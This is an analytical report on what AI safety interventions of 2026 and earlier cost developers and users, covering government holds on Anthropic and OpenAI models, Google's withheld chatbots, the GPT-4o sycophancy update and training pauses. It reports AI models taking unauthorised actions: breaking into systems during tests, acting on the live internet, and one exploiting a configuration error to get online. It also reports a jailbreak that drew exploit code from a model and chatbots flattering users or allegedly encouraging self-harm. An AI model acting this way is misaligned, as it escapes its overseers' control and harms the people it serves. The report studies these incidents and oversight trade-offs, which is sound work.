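Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone. A legal guide in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos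 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government cited national security but gave no specifics in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

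Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts were for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government may have had other evidence that it didn't publish.

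The administration's motives were also unclear. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* could not establish whether officials had acted out of concern for national security, disdain for Anthropic, or both. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. If officials withdrew the model to punish Anthropic, that was not safety oversight, and the resulting losses are little evidence of how much safety oversight harms developers.

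On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and address them.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Fable 5 was therefore slightly less useful when users regained access to it.

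### Approval "customer by customer"

OpenAI faced a similar intervention before Fable 5 had returned. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had made the request so that the government could test the security of new models before wider release. The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and the public got the model on 9 July.

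It is hard to tell how voluntary the restrictions on GPT 5.6 were. OpenAI described them as a request, and an executive order earlier in June had directed agencies to set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies could give the government up to 30 days of early access, as Fortune reported. But Tom's Hardware cited sources who said Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. After the restrictions ended, OpenAI said it had received a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying OpenAI had never needed permission. Developers could not tell from this episode whether they would be free to refuse a similar request.

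### What the interventions cost

Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 order, arguing that it disarmed the people who protect computer systems (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The National Security Agency lost access to Mythos while testing it, according to Tech Brew. A legal start-up sued the government, claiming that losing Fable 5 had done its business "existential" harm. These are complaints from people who wanted the model back, and nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired or the products that failed.

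Anthropic's main argument against the order was that older models could find the same flaws. If so, the order prevented little harm, but ordinary defenders also lost little, because they could have done that work with Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The loss was probably larger for the few organisations that needed the full abilities of Mythos 5.

Some researchers lost access to useful features of Fable 5 because Anthropic had secretly made the model less helpful to people building rival AI systems. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the company apologised and promised to tell users when it restricted them. An estimate of the harm from the government's order should exclude these losses, because they came from Anthropic's own policy.

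The delays were short but not trivial for the companies. If a frontier model sells well for six months before a better one replaces it, a 13-day delay is 7% of that time and a 19-day delay is 10%. Society lost a smaller share of the benefit, because most people could use an older model in the meantime.

Some demands on developers will last longer. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models, technical staff to work with them, and significant computing power. Other projects can't use that staff time or computing power, although the joint research might lead to better safeguards.

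Security experts also warned of a chilling effect, in which AI companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on because the companies fear punishment. Anthropic's new classifier is a small step in that direction, since it blocks behaviour that the company considered routine defensive work. But this is one case, and Anthropic made the change under direct government pressure. To find a wider chilling effect, one would have to know what OpenAI, Google and others decided not to build after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

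### What AI laws have done so far

There is less evidence on whether legislation has slowed developers. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it can affect companies in 2026 only as they prepare for it. The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet either.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. Several of them had already published frameworks, so, judging from its requirements, the law has probably added mostly paperwork. There seems to be no published measurement of what developers have spent on complying.

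Forecasts of the effects of AI laws are easier to find than measurements. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, another think tank, had helped produce the cost estimates behind this prediction and objected that the Center had misused them. The highest estimates applied only to companies that weren't yet doing anything the law would require, and only to their high-risk systems, which the researchers expected to be a small minority of AI systems. The dispute was about a draft of the law, so it can't settle what the final version has cost.

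Companies have also held products back from Europe, but the best-known cases involve laws other than AI laws. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The dispute was over data protection law, the same law that preceded the collapse in new phone apps. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones and blamed the EU's competition rules. European users did lose something in both cases, but neither case shows how safety rules affect developers. A company arguing with a regulator also has a reason to blame the regulator for a delay.

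Illinois offers a clearer example of a withdrawal. In August 2025 it banned AI systems from providing therapy. The Associated Press reported the next month that some apps had blocked users in states with such bans. The makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, complained to users in Illinois that the law had banned apps like theirs but not general chatbots. Illinois may have lost a specialised product without removing much of the danger if people in distress turned to a general chatbot instead, but the ban helped them if Ash gave worse advice than they would have found elsewhere. Counting the apps that left can't show which happened.

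### Do rules drive innovation away?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to American models would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), which quotes him, also quotes an investor who called the restrictions "hugely bearish". Scientific American interviewed an expert, Woodward, who feared that customers would stop relying on American companies and Chinese ones would take the market.

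There is little evidence so far that these predictions have come true. Axios reported that use of Chinese open-source models had surged in the weeks before its article, but it linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs, which would have favoured cheap Chinese models even without a government order. A lasting shift to Chinese models would show that American companies had lost business, but it wouldn't show that innovation had slowed worldwide. Such a shift could still make the world more dangerous if the Chinese models had weaker safeguards.

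The opposing view is that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is mostly a myth. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI advances spread too quickly for deregulation to buy a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears within months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it by a few weeks. For a single company, though, quick imitation makes a delay more harmful, because two weeks is a larger share of a short lead.

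Abiri's claim that regulation often speeds up innovation has weaker support. He says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, which had no general AI law, and $9 billion in China, which had binding rules for chatbots. These figures are hard to reconcile with his claim, though they don't show that China's rules drove investors away, because the United States had a large lead before either country regulated AI. He also cites companies that say good governance streamlined their work, but companies that found it useless have less reason to say so.

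Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, call the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. They point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident in the United States fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, as safety rules became stricter. These figures are good evidence that flying became safer, and passengers' trust surely helped airlines grow, but they don't show how many useful aircraft were never built because certification was too expensive.

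Eguiluz and colleagues also use "innovation" to mean responsible innovation. That definition excludes harmful products, but it does not address good products that a regulator stops by mistake. They attribute such failures to badly designed rules rather than to regulation itself. This makes their thesis hard to disprove, because any rule that suppresses good ideas can be called badly designed.

Neither side has shown how AI rules affect the number of good ideas. Critics of regulation can point to real delays and withdrawals, but not to a measured fall in invention. Its defenders are right that nobody has shown that it does great harm, but this is far from showing that the harm is small, especially when the most demanding laws have barely begun to apply.

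### Strict rules and unpredictable ones

Many critics of the 2026 interventions accepted government oversight in principle. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

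Suppose a start-up is deciding whether to build a legal assistant on a new frontier model. It will gain 10 units if the model stays available, but lose 30 if the model becomes unavailable after clients have come to depend on it. Under a strict but predictable rule, government testers examine every new model for 30 days, and the model then stays on the market. The start-up begins a month late and still gains nearly 10 units.

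Under an unpredictable system, models are released immediately, but each has a 30% chance of being suddenly withdrawn for 19 days. The start-up now expects to lose 2 units (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2), so it doesn't build the assistant. The strict system didn't stop the project, although it keeps a model off the market about five times as long as the unpredictable system's average of about 6 days.

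The two interventions fit this pattern loosely. OpenAI learned of the government's concerns before release, so customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's customers had been using Fable 5 for three days when they lost access, and some had to search their own software for tools that depended on it. The lawsuit and the experts' open letter were both about Fable 5. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of surprise, because the Fable 5 order was also stricter: it was compulsory and lasted longer. The managers' experiment has the same limitation, because people reading about possible laws may have feared either strict rules or uncertainty about what the rules would be.

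Government policy had also changed quickly. When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". A year later, he reportedly warned Altman not to release a model without approval. A developer that relied on his promise would have prepared for the wrong rules.

Predictable rules can still reduce innovation. The American drug law of 1962 clearly required companies to prove that their drugs worked, yet the number of new drugs fell sharply. Clear thresholds also encourage gaming. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in the same Axios article that developers could game the benchmarks that regulation relied on.

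One modest remedy would be to agree on how to judge a jailbreak before anyone has to act on one. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. With a published scale, both the company and the government could have known in advance whether such a finding justified withdrawing a model. But the companies drafting the scale would lose sales if they had to withdraw a model, so they have a reason to set the threshold for withdrawal too high.

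## What became of the AI products and papers that internal reviewers held back before 2026?

The government interventions of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know what they prevented. Older decisions inside AI companies are easier to judge, because most of the disputed products and papers have since come out, from the same company or another. Google's refusal to release its first chatbots is the best documented of these decisions and the hardest to classify. Other companies turned the same idea into some of the most popular software in the world, and families blamed one of those products for their children's deaths.

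### Google's first chatbots

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a program that could hold a convincing conversation as a side project. Google described the program, named Meena, in a research paper in early 2020. His team wanted a limited release like that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first shared only with researchers because it feared a flood of deceptive text. Google's leadership refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, gave this account in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished.

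Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and hold a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not approve the demonstration. Instead, in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto or a paper aeroplane. Pichai also asked both men to stay but did not promise a release. They left late in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

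Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that the model was sentient. He says the company dropped the plan after his claim caused controversy among the staff.

Safety was probably only one of Google's reasons. A spokesman said the company had barred the chatbot from wider release for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. Current and former employees said executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of the company's revenue. Withholding a product to protect advertising is not safety oversight, and nobody outside Google can say how much each motive counted.

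OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, based partly on technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, suggested that a score of 80 or 85% on "fairness" might be enough to release a product, although engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, so some of the delay may have been useful. But competition seems to have made Google's leaders accept risks they had refused before.

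### The rise and bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI's app lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures or invented characters. By March 2023 the company was valued at more than $1 billion but had no revenue, as Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its app grew to more than 20 million monthly users. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal that also brought back Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues.

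In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had neither told her nor offered help when her son wrote about suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Other families sued too. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms were not immediately available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and Google says it had no part in developing Character.AI's products.

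Several states have also sued. Kentucky did so in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. In October Kentucky released an unredacted version of its complaint, which alleges that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. The Indian Express reports in *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges* that it isn't clear how those conversations came about.

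Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy on their own.

A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the Character.AI app in December. It bid $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other benefits, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Both sales needed approval from a judge, who was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. Private lawsuits and government investigations were still open when Character.AI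 announced the result.

### Was Google's refusal a mistake?

Whether the idea was good depends on what one takes it to be. A general assistant that people can talk to was probably a good idea. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Popularity doesn't prove that the benefit exceeds the harm, but it is hard to believe that so many people gained nothing. If the idea was good, Google made a mistake by not releasing such an assistant. The mistake hurt Google much more than society, because OpenAI released a similar product about a year after De Freitas and Shazeer resigned.

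If the families' allegations are broadly true, a companion with weak safeguards that teenagers can confide in for hours looks like a bad idea. Google's refusal kept that product off its own services but didn't prevent its release elsewhere. The refusal may even have moved the idea somewhere with weaker oversight, since a start-up has no search business or long-established brand to protect.

Google's reviewers may not have foreseen the harm either. According to the Journal, people inside the company worried about bias, accuracy and offensive answers. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler. The Journal doesn't mention anyone worrying that a lonely teenager might fall in love with a chatbot. If reviewers stop a harmful product for an unrelated reason, they were lucky, and that success is no reason to trust their next refusal more.

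Google could also have released something narrower, starting with access for outside researchers, which De Freitas and Shazeer had requested. A later public version could have admitted only adults, refused romantic role-play and, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, limited the length of conversations. It could also have directed anyone who mentioned suicide to human help, which would have addressed part of Garcia's complaint. These restrictions would not have made the chatbot worse at tasks such as explaining a tax form.

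It is less certain how well they would have protected children. Character.AI announced in October 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, that it would check users' ages and end open-ended chats for those under 18, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including one that produces romantic stories. A year later, 40 attorneys general warned that users could get around the limits and that a buyer could reverse them, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). (Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18.)

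A careful release by Google would not have stopped a start-up from launching a product carelessly. But it might have kept the two researchers at Google, where an engineer would at least have had to ask permission to add romantic characters.

### The first version of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company's own leaders objected to a release because they did not want to speed up the race to build more capable AI. The race sped up anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that it was by then not as far ahead of what the public could already use.

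If a release in the summer of 2022 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed the race by up to about five months, and users went without a useful assistant for the same period. Whether the delay avoided harm or was an error of omission therefore depends mostly on whether an earlier race would have been bad for the world, which the history of Claude can't show.

Anthropic's own loss is easier to see. OpenAI's chatbot became the famous one, and Anthropic had to catch up. But Anthropic survived, and it made its stock market debut four years later.

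### Google's review of research papers

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as analyzing faces or classifying people by race or gender. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They also removed references to Google's products from the paper.

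In a more famous dispute that became public the same month, Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and for complaining about the demand in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. When Pichai presented LaMDA five months later, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, wrote that Google had tried to stifle research critical of an approach it was already planning to promote.

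Gebru's paper came out in March 2021, and researchers have cited it thousands of times. If its ideas were good, society benefited from them, though Google lost Gebru. The paper on recommendations also came out, but with less that could embarrass Google, and so probably less that could warn readers.

Google probably did not resist Gebru's paper for safety reasons, since it is hard to see how anyone could use an account of language models' biases and environmental impact to cause harm. Safety also does not easily explain both of Google's decisions in 2020, when it held back a chatbot as too risky and then resisted a paper on the risks of such systems. A wish to protect its reputation would explain both. This does not prove that reputation was the motive, since different people may have made the two decisions, and the paper may have had real flaws.

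The episode also shows why one can't judge from a few published papers how much a review suppresses. Gebru was well known and had co-authors outside Google, so her paper was difficult to suppress. A junior researcher who heard what had happened to her could have chosen a different topic.

### The GPT-4o update

Reviewers' concerns can also be overruled. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made several changes at once. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

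Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

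Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, while others favoured it because users came back more often. On that account, the reviewers had identified the problem and were overruled in favour of a growth target. OpenAI's account suggests they had only a vague unease, which is much harder to act on.

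Either way, the launch was an error of commission. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Holding this one back for a few weeks would have delayed some modest improvements, such as fresher data, while launching it risked harming a large part of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's procedures made this mistake more likely. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no test before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. That should catch more bad updates, but it will also delay some good ones, because testers' impressions can be wrong. OpenAI gave no figure for how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine,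 so outsiders can't estimate how many good updates the new rule will delay.

### Meta's automated reviews

While OpenAI was giving more weight to human judgment, Meta was planning to rely on it less. People at Meta had reviewed almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would then check that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that involved new risks or whose teams asked for more feedback.

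Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and audited the results. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people kept checking the systems. A short questionnaire could also save many modest features whose creators would not bother with longer paperwork.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The internal documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to call low-risk.

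Much depends on who decides that a project is routine. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes a year and 20 of them are harmful. If the questionnaire sends 15 of the harmful ones to human reviewers and filters out most of the harmless ones, the reviewers can study the dangerous projects more carefully than before. But if product teams describe those 15 as routine, the reviewers never see them. The GPT-4o update suggests another problem, since a questionnaire can cover only the risks its writers have thought of.

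In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. Its chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Meta doesn't seem to have published any figures that would let outsiders check his claim. Without such figures, they can't tell whether the change led to more harmful launches, let through good features that reviewers would have blocked, or both.

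### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are known because something unusual happened in each. LaMDA's inventors resigned and founded a billion-dollar company, ChatGPT's success then made Google's caution look foolish, and GPT-4o's users could see the flattery for themselves. Far fewer people remember Bubble Characters, a chatbot for young people that Google had dropped by July 2023, and most refused ideas probably leave even less evidence. Fortune (2023) could not establish whether concern for children had anything to do with Google's decision, and the product might have been harmless fun or another source of lawsuits.

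Reviewers seem to make more mistakes than they do because the public is more likely to hear about the good ideas they refused than the bad ones. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 ideas, of which 30 are good and 70 are bad. The public eventually hears about one in ten of the good ones, because the people who proposed them succeed with them elsewhere, but only one in a hundred of the bad ones, because harms that never happened don't get reported. On average, it hears about 3 good ideas and 0.7 bad ones. About 80% of the refusals it hears about were therefore mistakes, compared with 30% of all refusals.

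The public record of approvals is distorted the other way, because only harmful launches make headlines. Someone who relies on famous cases could therefore conclude that reviewers are both too strict and too lax, however good they really are. The release holds of 2026 are no more typical, since they were front-page news too. To learn how often reviewers stop good ideas, someone would have to follow up ordinary refusals, including those of obscure products like Bubble Characters.

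## What have the safety delays of 2026 cost OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training in 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies say that slowing down was expensive, but neither seems to have given a figure. Outsiders can see which models came out and when, but not which would have come out without the delays or what engineers would have built if they had not moved to security work.

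### What set off the delays

The Hugging Face break-in in July was the best known of several incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Five days later, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August, because early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

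### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August. It also shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

OpenAI was training models again by September, when a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

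During that second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. On 18 November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it was still holding back.

It is harder to say how much computing power OpenAI moved to safety. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's estimate for its new monitoring. If running a model takes 100 units of computing power, monitoring it takes about 20 more, or a sixth of the total. Monitoring takes a smaller share of the whole company's computing power if OpenAI does not monitor all its work this way. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what share of its computing power it took from other research.

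OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after July. Some of the increase came from new hires, so other projects lost less staff time than the figure suggests. For example, if safety work rose from 100 workweeks to 177 and new hires supplied 40 of the extra 77, other projects would have lost 37.

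### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's first hold of the year came before any of these incidents became public. The Next Web reports that the company withheld its most powerful model, Mythos, called for an industry slowdown, and then released the model anyway. During the hold, some makers of sensitive and widely used software could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own products, according to Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different*. So the hold affected ordinary customers more than the organisations with the most urgent use for the model. It ended for the public in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with safeguards.

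In April the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams paused developing new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. In mid-August Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, but by the start of September it had paused some training too.

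The largest measure was Anthropic's decision to move the pretraining of its next model from November to January, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

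By then Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to their use in research on making future models more capable. Anthropic may still use such a model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

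The research time lost by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can go on using. Suppose the new model would let researchers do 10% more work per day. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken just under 13 days with the new one, so they lose a little more than a day. If the new model would double their speed, they lose a week. The rule therefore delays research more as AI takes over more of the work, which is the situation Amodei designed it for.

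The table gives the status of each measure in early December 2026 and what people outside the companies can check.

| Measure | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Over after two weeks | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Over since 1 October | At least one software flaw that OpenAI found during its security tests |
| Hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Still in place on 18 November | Whether the model is on sale |
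| Anthropic's staff transfers | More than 100 people in the latest round | Little beyond what staff choose to say |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | In place until January or later | Almost nothing until the model appears |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Newly announced | Almost nothing |

METR could check more than the public can, since Anthropic has let its researchers see internal data and interview staff.

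### The costs the companies claim

Neither company gives much detail. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Amodei's one concrete argument about the six weeks is that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. But that loss falls mostly on Anthropic's shareholders, since customers can use a rival's model.

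Anthropic may not have lost much of its lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI also had to slow down that autumn, by about as much. If both companies stop for similar periods, their relative positions hardly change, although everyone gets the next models later.

An OpenAI survey gives a rough idea of how much the September pause could have slowed research. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By that measure, if a team of ten lost those agents during the pause, the effect was about the same as losing four colleagues for 11 days. This is probably an overestimate, because the pause applied only to the most capable models, and people may overstate what they would give up in a hypothetical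 trade.

A shortage of chips makes OpenAI's losses harder to estimate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because so many people were using Astra. If OpenAI could use idle training chips to serve customers, the pause cost less than it seems. But the shortage also made the new monitoring more expensive, because customers or researchers wanted every chip it used. If OpenAI's output fell that month, the shortage alone could have been the cause.

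### Can anyone see the delays from outside?

Judging by its releases, the industry does not appear to have slowed down. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two pauses, and its *Safety* page dates another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Google and Meta released Argon and Wonder, respectively, and Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* suggests that these models might make both companies more competitive.

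However, launches mostly reflect work done months earlier. Anthropic would have pretrained Fable 5.2 before it delayed the next model, so we can't use the November release to judge the effect of that delay. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Those models are missing from the list, and outsiders can't tell how many there were.

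Google is also a poor comparison group, because it has its own launch reviews and had its own break-ins to investigate. Each company releases so few leading models a year that one unusually good or late model could outweigh the effect of a short pause.

A capability index may be no more precise than a list of launches for measuring the effect of a six-week delay. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.7 points. But the best score rises only when someone releases a better model, and if that happens every two months, each increase is about 2.5 points. A six-week delay at one company would postpone one of those increases, or have no effect on the best score if a rival's model was ahead anyway. A difference of a point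 or two between models can also come from which tests they took.

The timing also rules out an early answer. A model that starts pretraining in January 2027 can't affect any score from 2026, with or without a delay. Estimating the effect later would require knowing how the index would have moved if pretraining had begun in November.

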